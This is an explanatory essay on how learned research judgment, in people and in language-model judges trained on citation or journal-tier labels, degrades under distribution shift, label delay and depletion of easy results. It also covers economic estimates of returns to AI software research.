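# How the payoffs of research change, and what that does to learned research judgment

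## What a learned research judgment is fitted to

Research judgment, or research taste, is the ability to tell in advance which research is worth doing. A doctoral student needs it to pick a thesis topic, and an AI company needs it to divide computing power among experiments. People learn much of it by seeing some projects succeed and others fail. AI researchers now train language models on large records of past research to make similar judgments. Both kinds of judgment are useful only as long as future successful projects resemble past ones.

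The payoff of a project is the value of its outcome by a stated measure, such as the citations a paper receives or a new method's gain on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems). A label is the recorded outcome that a person or model learns from. Label delay is the time between choosing a project and knowing its outcome, which may be hours for a small experiment and years for a new line of work. A research judge is a model trained on past outcomes to predict which ideas or projects will have high payoffs. A research agent is an AI system that proposes and carries out research. A direction is a family of projects that share a problem or a method.

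### From past projects to a rule

Developers fit a judge by collecting descriptions of past projects, labeling each one, and adjusting a model until its predictions match the labels as often as possible. The model can then score projects nobody has tried.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define the impact of a paper p as its expected citations over all future years, I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + …, where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t after publication. Nobody can observe that sum, so they used cit­ation counts to date. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they paired papers from the same subfield and a similar publication period, and labelled the more cited paper in each pair as the preferred one. They kept the 720,341 pairs in which the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 10 and 2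 citations meets both conditions, while a pair with 100 and 80 fails the second. During training, the model reads the two titles and abstracts, writes out some reasoning and names one paper. It receives a reward of 1 if that paper is the more cited one and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm makes the kind of output that earned the reward more likely.

The pairing already limits what such a judge can learn. It removes the advantage of older papers and of fields with many readers, as intended, but it also means the judge is never trained on whether a project in physics is a better use of effort than one in mathematics.

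In symbols, let x stand for the features of a project that are known beforehand and y for its payoff. A judge is a function f that takes x and returns a prediction of y. Training makes the average error of f small on past records, and those records come from a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting a project with features x and payoff y. That distribution splits into two factors:

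P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) describes which projects come up for consideration, and P(y|x) describes how projects with given features turn out. A low error on past records is evidence about future projects only if both factors stay roughly the same. Nonstationarity means that the process that produces payoffs changes over time.

### What the label records

Developers have fitted or tested judges on very different labels, and the label determines what "worth doing" means for each judge. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to using citations as the label because they build up over years, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and are not available when a reviewer decides. They instead use the standing of the journal that published the work, in four tiers. The input is a short pitch containing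 the research question and its theoretical framing, with methods, results and names removed. They describe the tier as an institutional proxy, not as the true quality of the research.

Other labels come from people's preferences and choices. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) uses 92 pairwise comparisons to test whether models can pick out the AI safety proposals that experienced safety researchers prefer. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses as its reference the papers that a research community produced after a cutoff date. It states that a match shows agreement with the community's later choices but does not measure merit, since a proposal that nobody took up may still have been good.

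The label closest to the ordinary meaning of success is the result of running the project, but it takes a lot of work to obtain. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used 35 unpublished ideas that experts had implemented, about half from a language model and half from human specialists. Each idea took 103.4 hours on average, or about 3,600 hours in all, and the result was 33 usable labels. Citation counts provide hundreds of thousands of labels because the scientific community has already done the work of producing them.

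Citation counts arrive late. Tong and colleagues tested on papers from 2025 using citation counts from 22 July 2026, roughly seven to nineteen months after publication. That is a short period for a quantity defined over all future years, and they acknowledge that some papers attract little notice at first and become influential much later. The full label delay is even longer, because work on a paper begins well before publication.

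### A small example

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals a year and can pay for 20. Half are method-tuning projects, which adjust an existing technique to improve its results, and half are data-collection projects, which gather new material to learn from. In past records, tuning projects succeeded 30% of the time and data-collection projects 10%. A judge fitted to those records ranks every tuning project above every data-collection project, so the funder pays for 20 tuning projects and can expect 20 × 0.30 = 6 successes.

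Now suppose the rates swap, so that tuning projects succeed 10% of the time and data-collection projects 30%. If the funder keeps following the old ranking, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.10 = 2. Drawing the 20 projects by lot would give 4, because the average of the two rates is 20%. The fitted judge was the best available policy before the swap, but now does half as well as chance. Reversing the ranking would give 6.

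The average success rate across all 100 proposals is 20% both before and after the swap. A funder who could observe the whole field would see no change in this average, even though the funder's own results had fallen by two thirds.

Label delay determines how long this goes on. If outcomes take two years to become known, the funder chooses two rounds of projects after the swap before the first disappointing label comes in. Those two rounds produce 4 expected successes, when they could have produced 12.

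### Four changes that can break the rule

**The mix of available projects, P(x).** Suppose the success rates stay at 30% for tuning and 10% for data collection, but only 10 of next year's 100 proposals are for tuning. The funder takes all 10 and fills the remaining places with data-collection projects, for 10 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.10 = 4 expected successes. That is down from 6, but the ranking is still correct and no other choice would have given more expected successes. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) calls this covariate shift, meaning that P(x) differs between training and use while P(y|x) stays the same. It does harm when the judge has seen few examples like the new projects, because the fitted rule may then be little better than a guess.

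**The payoff of a given project, P(y|x),** can change, as it does in the example's swap. This is usually called concept drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with a person who reads property news while looking for an apartment. Articles about dwellings are relevant and articles about holiday homes are not. Once the person buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the reverse is true, although the articles have not changed. In research, one cause is depletion, the fall in a direction's payoff as people take its easier results. A new technique or a much larger computing budget can also cause a structural break, which is a sudden and lasting change in the relation between a project's features and its payoff.

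Proposals reveal a change in the mix as soon as they arrive, but they don't reveal a change in P(y|x) when the mix stays the same. Gama and colleagues note that methods for handling the second kind of change typically depend on feedback about how well past predictions turned out, so label delay limits how early anyone can respond.

**The definition of y can change.** Projects turn out as they would have before, but people change what they count as success. Let z be everything that came out of a project and m the measure applied to it, so that y = m(z). The relation between x and z stays the same, but a new measure m′ replaces m, as when a funder switches from counting citations to counting publications in leading journals. If tuning projects succeed 10% of the time by the new measure and data-collection projects 30%, the arithmetic is identical to that of the swap, and no one can tell the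 two cases apart from the labels alone. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list "class definition change" among the names that earlier authors gave to any change in P(y|x).

The two kinds of change are still worth separating because they have different remedies. When the definition changes, old projects remain good evidence if someone recorded enough detail to rescore them by the new measure. When the way projects turn out really changes, rescoring does not help because the old projects took place under conditions that no longer hold.

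**The outcome y can also depend on the judge's own choices.** In the three cases above, outcomes change for reasons outside the judge. But a judge that directs money and effort also shapes the record its successor will learn from, so the distribution is better written as P(x, y; f), to show that it depends partly on the rule f.

Part of this dependence concerns which labels exist. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point to credit scoring, where applicants rejected under the old model are missing from the data used to train the next one. The funder in the example has the same problem. After the swap, it gets new labels only for tuning projects, which do badly, while the recorded rate for data-collection projects stays at 10%. If the funder pools old and new records, the estimate for tuning falls from 30% towards 10% but never reaches it, so the ranking never reverses, however many years of data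 the funder adds.

The choices can also change the payoffs. A performative effect is a change in outcomes caused by a prediction or by acting on it. When a widely used judge favours one direction, so many researchers may work on it that each adds less. This is called crowding, and it makes the favoured projects turn out worse than predicted. The direction may instead benefit from lock-in, an advantage it gains because people built tools, data and hardware for it. Its projects then turn out better than predicted, which seems to confirm the judge's ranking even though the ranking helped to cause those results.

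In research, P(x) and P(y|x) probably often shift together, since a new method changes both what people propose and what works. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set this case aside because they thought it was rarer in practice and so hard that they considered it impossible to solve.

### Whether retraining is enough

Researchers disagree about how serious this is for AI systems that choose research. Some regard judgment as a form of prediction, which models can learn from feedback like any other. In the online discussion *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, one participant argues that the best human researchers may learn about ten times as much per experiment as those at the 90th percentile, despite having nearly the same brains and experience, and infers that there is plenty of room above the human level. A reply allows that training AI systems to have very good research taste might be "somewhat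 tricky" but holds that it "doesn't seem that hard" if they practise predicting results. A model can learn from tens of thousands of experiments, which is not practical for a person, and can then skip those whose results it predicts with confidence. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this skill by asking models to predict the scores of experiments that an AI system has carried out, and likewise treats the skill as valuable because a correct prediction saves the computing power that the experiment would have used.

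If judgment is prediction, drift is mainly a maintenance problem. Gama and colleagues describe the standard procedure as a loop in which a model predicts, its operators compare the prediction with the label when it arrives, and they update the model. None of the four changes rules this out in principle, and faster experiments would shorten the loop.

The opposing argument is that the most consequential choices come when past outcomes are least informative. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing which mountain to climb, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to climb it. Tactical choices produce many labels quickly. A decision to open a new direction has few close precedents, and it may take years to learn whether it was a good one. By then, the conditions in which it was made may be gone. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who built AI agents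 that outperformed human researchers on one well-specified alignment problem, make a similar distinction. They want to hand such problems to agents so that people can work on "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment".

The scarcity of precedents is not enough to support that last step. Human researchers also learned their judgment from past outcomes, and from far fewer of them, so a break from past patterns that misleads a trained model may mislead an experienced scientist just as badly. People would have an advantage only if they could reason about why a direction should work, without relying on its resemblance to earlier successes, and models could not learn to do the same. The case for retraining is also incomplete, because it assumes that the necessary labels will arrive. Judges trained on papers through 2024 predicted citations for 2025 papers well, but that test covers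 only one year and only projects that people had chosen to complete.

The funder could get the missing labels by reserving 4 of its 20 places for data-collection projects. While the old ranking holds, this lowers the expected number of successes a year from 6 to 5.2 (16 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.10). After the swap, the same reserve raises the expected number from 2 to 2.8, and it supplies the only evidence from which retraining could reverse the ranking.

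## How trained judges perform on later research

Developers usually use a temporal holdout test to check whether a judge stays accurate. They fit the judge to records up to a cutoff date and score it on work that appeared later. Three studies from 2026 use versions of this test. One concerns citations, another concerns journal standing, and the third compares AI agents' proposals with the papers researchers later published.

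### Citation judges on papers from 2025

Tong and colleagues trained eight language models on their citation pairs, then tested each on 1,000 pairs from the same years as the training data, with no papers in common, and on 904 pairs from 2025. Both papers in a 2025 pair came out in the same month and had the same subject labels, but one had at least twice as many citations as the other. Each model judged every pair in both orders and scored only if it chose the right paper both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

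The judge built on Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 82.7% on the first test and 83.1% on the 2025 papers. The judge built on Qwen2.5-32B, from the previous Qwen generation, fell from 81.5% to 73.9%. That fall is about four times the typical sampling error for tests of this size, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Three smaller Qwen2.5 judges also lost about seven or eight points. The smallest Qwen2.5 judge gained four points and a judge built on Meta's Llama 3.1 gained one, but both started around 60%, so their scores had less room to fall.

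The table gives the accuracy that Tong and colleagues report for each field, in percent.

| Field | Qwen3-30B judge, training years | Qwen3-30B judge, 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B judge, training years | Qwen2.5-32B judge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 83.5 | 85.7 | 82.7 | 70.7 |
| Mathematics | 89.7 | 86.5 | 86.8 | 73.1 |
| Physics | 81.2 | 83.3 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| Other fields | 77.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 73.5 |
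| All | 82.7 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

The older judge lost 12 points in computer science and less than two in physics. Computer science may change faster, or the judge may have learned physics better, since physics supplied 83% of the training pairs and computer science only 10%. The mathematics result is the least certain because it uses only 104 pairs and the papers in a pair could be as few as 12 citations apart, while the first test required a gap of at least 32.

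In computer science and physics, the minimum gap stayed at 32 citations. A 2025 paper had little time to build up such a lead, so each pair contains an early success and a paper that drew much less notice, which may make the pairs easier to judge. Scores on the two tests are therefore not quite comparable, and an unchanged score does not prove that nothing changed. Comparing different judges on the same 2025 pairs is safer.

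### What the base models already knew

Both judges learned from the same citation data, but their developers started from different base models, or general language models. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before any of the test papers existed. It released the Qwen3 versions in late July and early August 2025, so their training text could have included papers from the first seven months of the test year and discussion of those papers.

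The base models' scores before citation training fit this explanation. Qwen3-30B did slightly better on the 2025 pairs than on the earlier ones (71.7% against 69.7%), while Qwen2.5-32B did worse (59.3% against 63.5%). So 4.2 points of the older judge's 7.6-point fall were already present in its base model. The other 3.4 points arose because citation training added only 14.6 points on the 2025 pairs, compared with 18.0 on the earlier ones.

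Tong and colleagues checked whether the judges scored well only because the Qwen3 models had already seen the test papers. They compared scores on 638 pairs from January to July 2025 with scores on 194 pairs from September to December, after both models had been released. The larger judge scored 83.4% on the earlier pairs and 81.4% on the later ones, and the smaller scored 80.9% and 80.4%. They conclude that the judges learned stable signals of what researchers value.

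This rules out memory of the particular papers as the source of the later scores, but not recent knowledge of the field. A model trained on research up to mid-2025 could have learned which topics were gaining attention, and the later test papers appeared at most five months after its release, compared with three to fifteen months for Qwen2.5. The later sample is also small, and the difference between the two periods has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a fall as large as the older judge's would be just compatible with the result.

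The way developers build a test can also hide a decline. *Test of Time* (2025) tested models with two kinds of questions based on the same scientific papers. Performance usually dropped for papers that appeared after the models' training cutoffs when the questions asked for missing words from the original text, but not when they were multi-step questions written by a language model. The lack of a decline is therefore weak evidence that a model did not benefit from its training data.

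Later information may also have entered through the training labels. Tong and colleagues collected papers up to 7 December 2025 and then restricted the training set to those published through 2024. The citation counts for the training papers therefore probably include citations made during 2025, which partly reflect what researchers valued in the test year. A developer who trained a judge at the end of 2024 would not have had those citations. They would help every judge in the study, including those whose scores fell.

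The newer base models' knowledge of the field plausibly explains much of the difference between the two generations, but this is not established, because the generations also differ in design and general ability. Developers could separate these causes by training copies of one model on text with different cutoff dates and then giving each copy the same citation training.

### An idea generator trained on the judge's verdicts

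Tong and colleagues also used one of their judges to train a model that proposes research. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025, the model read the title and abstract and wrote eight ideas for follow-up work. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Training made the model more likely to write ideas like the winners.

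The larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time on new starting papers from the same months, and 83.0% of the time on starting papers from August to December. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) decided each comparison by voting on which idea would receive more citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

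In support of this method, they report that the three graders' majority vote matched real citation counts for 84.4% of the pairs in their benchmark. That result covers published papers and does not show that the graders can predict which untried ideas will succeed. The generator, the judge and the graders all learned from earlier literature, so their judgments could still agree after the relation between ideas and payoffs had changed. The 83.0% figure shows that the generator can handle newer starting papers, but it is not evidence that the resulting ideas would succeed.

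The citation labels also contributed less than the headline result suggests. When a model without citation training replaced the judge, the resulting generator still won 73.0% of comparisons on papers from the same months. Since an even result would be 50%, about 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement came without citation labels.

### A judge trained on older journal decisions

Gong and colleagues tested an outdated judge more directly. They trained one copy of Qwen3-30B on 3,368 management research pitches from 2015–2020 and another on 4,479 pitches from a more recent set, all labelled by journal tier. Both judges then sorted 120 pitches from articles published after June 2025 into four tiers. The judge trained on older pitches got 46.7% right (56 pitches) and the one trained on recent pitches got 58.3% right (70 pitches), compared with 25% expected from guessing.

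The judge trained on older labels therefore had about two thirds of the recent judge's advantage over guessing. It also scored above a panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members, whose majority vote was right for 41.6% of the 89 pitches that did not end in a tie.

The judge tended to rate pitches too highly. It put about 50% too many in the top tier (roughly 45 instead of 30), so at least 15 of its 64 errors were overratings. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards, as submissions to journals grew and acceptance rates fell. If they are right, the judge's ranking of the pitches may be less out of date than its cutoff for the top tier, and a small set of recent labels might be enough to correct the boundaries between tiers.

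The size of the loss is uncertain. The older training set was 25% smaller, which could explain part of the gap, and the test had only 120 pitches. A combination of two recently trained models scored 60.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 69.2%. Both judges in the main comparison started from the mid-2025 version of Qwen3-30B, so the older judge combined old labels with recent general knowledge. A judge built in 2020 might have done worse.

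Gong and colleagues recommend periodic retraining, and their training costs were low. They report that training Qwen3-30B for one field took about eight hours on one A100, a data-center processor. A smaller model that scored slightly higher on the management test took about one hour. Training GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's commercial service cost about $10. Label delay is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to retraining than the cost of computing.

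### Proposals compared with the next year's papers

*IdeaTaste* tests AI agents that write proposals, without first training them on the payoffs of past projects. The agents could search literature through 2025 in four areas of AI research, including code generation and automated research. *IdeaTaste* then compares their proposals with 11,566 papers that human researchers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

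A language model summarised each proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checked whether a paper agreed with any of the most similar proposals under each heading. Headings where agreement was rarer counted for more. If a fraction p of the human papers matched another human paper under a heading, its weight was −log₂ p, which is 1 when half the papers matched and 4 when a sixteenth did.

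On average, the agents reached 18% of the human level, which is the degree to which the 2026 papers matched one another. That level was only 10.5% to 13.9% because researchers in the same area do different things, so the agents' proposals covered about 2% of the weighted content of the human papers. The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations much more often than their approaches and plans.

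A mismatch is not necessarily an error. A good proposal might have no matching 2026 paper because nobody else thought of it, because it needed scarce equipment, or because the matching paper came out later. The 2026 papers could also reflect events not covered in the agents' literature, which ended in 2025.

The result is also poor evidence that the agents' judgment had gone out of date. The two models that had finished training before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level, compared with 14% for the four newer models. One of the older models, Llama 4 Scout, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave it the lowest ratings, so agreement with later papers did not correspond to quality even within this study.

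Matching does not establish whether a proposal has merit, so eleven expert reviewers assessed 192 documents without being told which came from people and which from AI agents. On a scale from 0 to 100 for expected success, they gave the human papers an average of 70.7 and the AI proposals 50.4. AI proposals that matched a human paper averaged 54.2, and those without a match averaged 46.6. This suggests that the unmatched proposals were weaker on average and that most were not overlooked opportunities.

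Expected success is still a forecast, and the reviewers may share the preferences of the community that produced the papers. If so, they would undervalue an unusual direction for the same reasons that others ignored it. They also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so the blinding was incomplete and suspicion may have lowered some scores. The averages also don't hold for every case. One unmatched proposal received an overall rating of 75 from a reviewer who thought it was a human paper, while a 2026 paper received 25 from a reviewer who thought it was AI-written.

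### What temporal holdout tests miss

Matching test papers by date hides changes in the overall level of payoffs. Suppose two papers in a subfield would once have received 120 and 40 citations, and two similar papers now receive 60 and 20. A judge that picks the first paper in each pair is right both times, although the subfield's payoff has halved. Matching by subject similarly hides changes in the relative payoffs of different research directions. If every test pair in the funder example contained two tuning projects or two data-collection projects, the swap in success rates between the two kinds would not affect the judge's score. Gong and colleagues could detect a shift in standards because their judge assigned a tier to each pitch separately.

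Tests with short follow-up periods also mix change in the field with noise in the labels. *MIRAI* (2026) predicted the impact of papers across several test years and follow-up periods. Its predictions were more accurate for longer follow-up periods, which the study attributes to noise in early citation counts. The same noise could explain some of the Qwen2.5 judges' drop in accuracy on 2025 papers. In *MIRAI*, accuracy in computer science was stable across test years, and the overall decline came from physics and mathematics. The Qwen2.5-32B judge showed nearly the reverse for computer science and physics, so these studies do not support a general estimate of how quickly judgment becomes outdated in each field.

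A good score on later papers does not show that a model has learned how research changes. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) tested this by shuffling the publication years in the data given to five models that had done well on a temporal split. One model's score fell from 0.914 to 0.626, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The other four models' scores changed by no more than 0.025, so those models had relied on text and other features that did not depend on the year. Such features may keep working for a long time, but the test does not show when they will stop.

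Some newer studies cover longer periods. In *SciImpact* (2026), models given only titles and abstracts predicted citations with roughly the same accuracy for papers from each five-year period between 2001 and 2020. This does not show how a judge trained on the first period would do in the last. *Hakken* (2026) predicted discoveries from cutoff dates in different decades, and accuracy fell at much the same rate as the predictions reached further past each cutoff. That is evidence for lasting regularities in science, but predicting that a discovery will appear is different from predicting its payoff.

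The design of *Drift Happens* (2026) would suit a test of research judgment. *Drift Happens* trained models on scientific papers up to 2000, 2008, 2016 and 2024 and tested them on papers from other periods. Let M(i, j) be the score of a model trained up to period i and tested on period j. The study averages M(i, i + ℓ) over all training cutoffs i to find the typical score after a delay of ℓ periods. This separates the effect of delay from the difficulty of any one period, but the models were scored on how well they classified papers, not on how well they predicted the papers' payoffs.

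Averages of this kind can also hide a sudden break. Suppose ten judges, each with a different cutoff year, are tested one year later. Nine score 80%, and the tenth, trained before a break and tested after it, scores 60%. The average is 78%, which looks like mild aging. The individual scores would reveal the break, because every such judge would do badly.

Running the experiments would avoid the delay and noise of citations. In *DataSense-Bench*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to choose five sets of training data for a small model and rank them before any training. The researchers then trained the model on each set and measured the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified its best set in all three attempts at a tool-use task, but in only one of three attempts at a task in a computer terminal. No time had passed between the two tasks, so a fall in accuracy on later research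 may reflect a different kind of problem rather than the passage of time. A fair test would also give the later problems to a judge with up-to-date training.

None of these studies, and no other known published test, trains a judge of research payoffs before a known paradigm change and tests it afterwards. A paradigm change is a change in a field's basic methods and problems. Old papers and their citation counts would supply the labels, but today's language models were trained on text about the changes that followed. A fair test would need a base model trained only on text from before the change.

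## How easy results run out

Researchers tend to take a research direction's easier results first, so its payoff can fall even if the tools, budget and measure of success stay the same. A judge trained on the early years then expects too much of the later ones. The size of the error depends on how quickly results become harder to find, which economists have tried to measure for computer chips, crops, medicines and, more recently, AI software.

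### A model in which only luck matters

Successes can become rare even when attempts don't get worse on average. Suppose each attempt on a benchmark gets a score drawn at random from the same distribution, and researchers learn nothing from earlier attempts and get no new tools. An attempt succeeds if it beats every earlier score.

The first attempt is always a record, and the second has an even chance of beating it. The third is equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst of the three, so its chance is 1/3. By the same reasoning, the nth attempt sets a record with probability 1/n. *A record-driven growth process* (2008) notes that this is true for any distribution of scores, because a record depends only on their order.

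The expected number of records in n attempts is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. *Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (2015) gives the usual approximation, ln n + 0.577. The sum is about 5.2 for 100 attempts and 7.5 for 1,000, so the last 900 attempts add only 2.3 records on average, or about 0.26 per hundred. A judge fitted to the first 100 attempts would overstate the later success rate about twentyfold, even though its data were accurate and the later attempts were just as good.

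If the payoff is the size of the improvement, the error also depends on the distribution of scores. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best score after n attempts is n/(n + 1), which is 0.990 after 100 attempts and 0.999 after 1,000. The average gain per attempt in the first 100, counting from zero, is about a thousand times the average in the next 900. If scores instead have no ceiling, and the chance of exceeding a score s is 1/s² for s of at least 1, the expected best score rises from about 18 to 56 between the same two points, and the early average is only about four times the later one. A judge can therefore make a much larger error in a direction close to a natural limit than in one where rare, very large successes remain possible.

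Because the number of records grows with the logarithm of the total number of attempts, each doubling of that total adds about 0.7 records. To keep setting 0.7 records a year, a field must double its total every year.

### Research productivity and rising difficulty

Economists have found a similar pattern in industry. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues write the growth rate of a technology as the product of two terms:

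growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. A well-known example of its decline is in computer chips, whose density doubles about every two years under Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by the same factor. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports a study's estimate that this productivity falls about 6.8% a year, which halves it roughly every ten years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for agriculture and drug development, where steady progress also required substantially more research labor.

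The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Twenty doublings make a chip about a million times denser, so each researcher today adds far more transistors than a researcher did in the early 1970s. This record would show severe depletion to a judge whose label was the percentage gain, but none to one whose label was the number of transistors added.

Economists describe rising difficulty with an idea production function. In the form that Chan and colleagues use, A is the quality of the technology, E is research effort, and

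dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of E^λ / A^β. The parameter λ describes the effect of having more people work at the same time. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1 and doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. The parameter β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 1 and effort stays constant, the growth rate halves each time the technology doubles in quality.

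The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort. Along a path of steady growth, the technology doubles r times for each doubling of effort. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. At 6.8% a year, productivity takes a little over 40 years to fall by a factor of 18, and density doubled about 20 times in that period, so r is nearly 5. Chip research became much harder but still had a high return, because moderate growth in effort was enough to offset the difficulty.

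Results can also become harder to produce even when they have not run out. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, Bloom's co-author) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Innovators respond by studying longer or specializing, and both reduce what one person can do alone. Using patent records and the ages of 55,000 inventors, he found that age at first invention, specialization and team size had all risen over time.

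The cause of the fall in research productivity matters to anyone who uses human records to train a judge for AI research agents. If the easy results are gone, they are gone for AI agents as well as people. If people are slower because they need longer training, their productivity may be a poor guide to that of a system that has already absorbed most of the literature.

### Whether science has become less disruptive

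Citation data have produced a more disputed kind of evidence. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. They used the CD index, which measures whether later authors cite a work together with the sources it built on or cite it alone. It counts later works, usually over five years, in three groups: F works cite the paper but none of its references, B works cite both, and R works cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index is

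CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 12 scores 4/20, or 0.2. A score of 1 means that no one who cites the paper also cites its sources, as might happen when the paper replaces them.

A paper with no recorded references has no B or R, so it scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that such entries produced the decline. A fault in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from the original charts, although the analysis included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline in the average score almost disappeared, and a similar correction substantially reduced the decline for patents. They also opened 100 papers listed with no references and found that 93 did have some, so on their account the average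 fell because record-keeping improved.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics' dataset was poor. About 20% of the part they could check was not research, and the dataset included editorials, children's picture books and 456 *For Dummies* guides. When they excluded every work without references from that dataset, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also applied the critics' regression to the original data, using its separate term for works without references. The predicted disruptiveness index for papers fell by 0.082, close to the gap of 0.091 between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

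The regression is good evidence against the claim that missing references explain the whole decline. The size of the decline is still uncertain, because the fall of 0.082 is adjusted for changing citation habits, while the critics' simple averages are nearly flat. Percentile ranks can also change a lot when the underlying scores change little.

Even an undisputed decline would be indirect evidence that easy results are running out, because the index measures how later authors cite a paper, not how much a year of work produces. The average would also fall if scientists published the same number of disruptive papers each year and a growing number of ordinary ones.

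### Why a field can outlast its directions

Park and colleagues cite several studies that found disruptiveness rising in young or fast-changing fields, including AI and fetal surgery. We would expect this if individual research directions run out while new tools open others.

The record model can include new tools if the distribution of scores is allowed to change. *Records in a changing world* starts from the general rule that an attempt's chance of a record is the chance that it beats every earlier draw, whatever distribution each came from. In an extreme case, a new instrument arrives after 100 attempts and makes every new score higher than every old one. Attempt 101 is then certain to be a record, attempt 102 has an even chance, and the chances keep falling as they did from the first attempt. The next 100 attempts produce 5.2 records on average, compared with 0.7 without the instrument.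 A judge that had correctly learned the earlier slowdown would therefore underestimate the number of new records by a factor of more than seven.

Some directions in AI software research have much less room for improvement than others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency, researchers can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which would produce growth spurts that end as those parts approach their limits.

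New research directions do not necessarily make up for old ones running out. The 18-fold increase in chip researchers came despite all the new tools and methods that chipmakers adopted after the early 1970s, and would presumably have been larger without them.

### Estimates for AI software research

The return to research effort, r, is now part of the debate over whether AI progress could speed itself up. Software research reduces the computing power, or compute, needed to reach a given level of capability. If AI systems did all of this research, better software would provide more or better researchers, so effort E would grow in proportion to A. Substituting that into the idea production function gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

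*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by Epoch AI, estimated r by comparing improvements in software efficiency with the number of papers published in each subfield. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two subfields extend well below 1. *GATE* (2025) reports that an earlier survey by Erdil and colleagues found returns of about 1.25 across several kinds of software, including computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls that evidence inconclusive.

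Paper counts are a rough measure of effort. They leave out ideas borrowed from other subfields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's spending and staff. Software efficiency was roughly tripling each year, compute spending was growing about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. With compute given two thirds of the weight and staff one third, r is:

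1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

where each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same answer, about 1, by assuming that efficiency and effort both triple each year.

These figures describe a period when compute was growing quickly. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if only the number of researchers grew, the effective return would be about a third as large, which puts all their estimates below 1. That correction assumes a particular degree of substitution between compute and labor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this substitution using data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024. Both later joined Cunningham's team, whose paper calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

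Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes the more optimistic view that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues also think the evidence points that way. Using averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the paper-count estimates, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before, and that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. They assume r stays at that level and nothing else slows progress. They also warn that rapid compute growth may have inflated the estimates, while leaving out improvements made after a model's main training may have lowered them.

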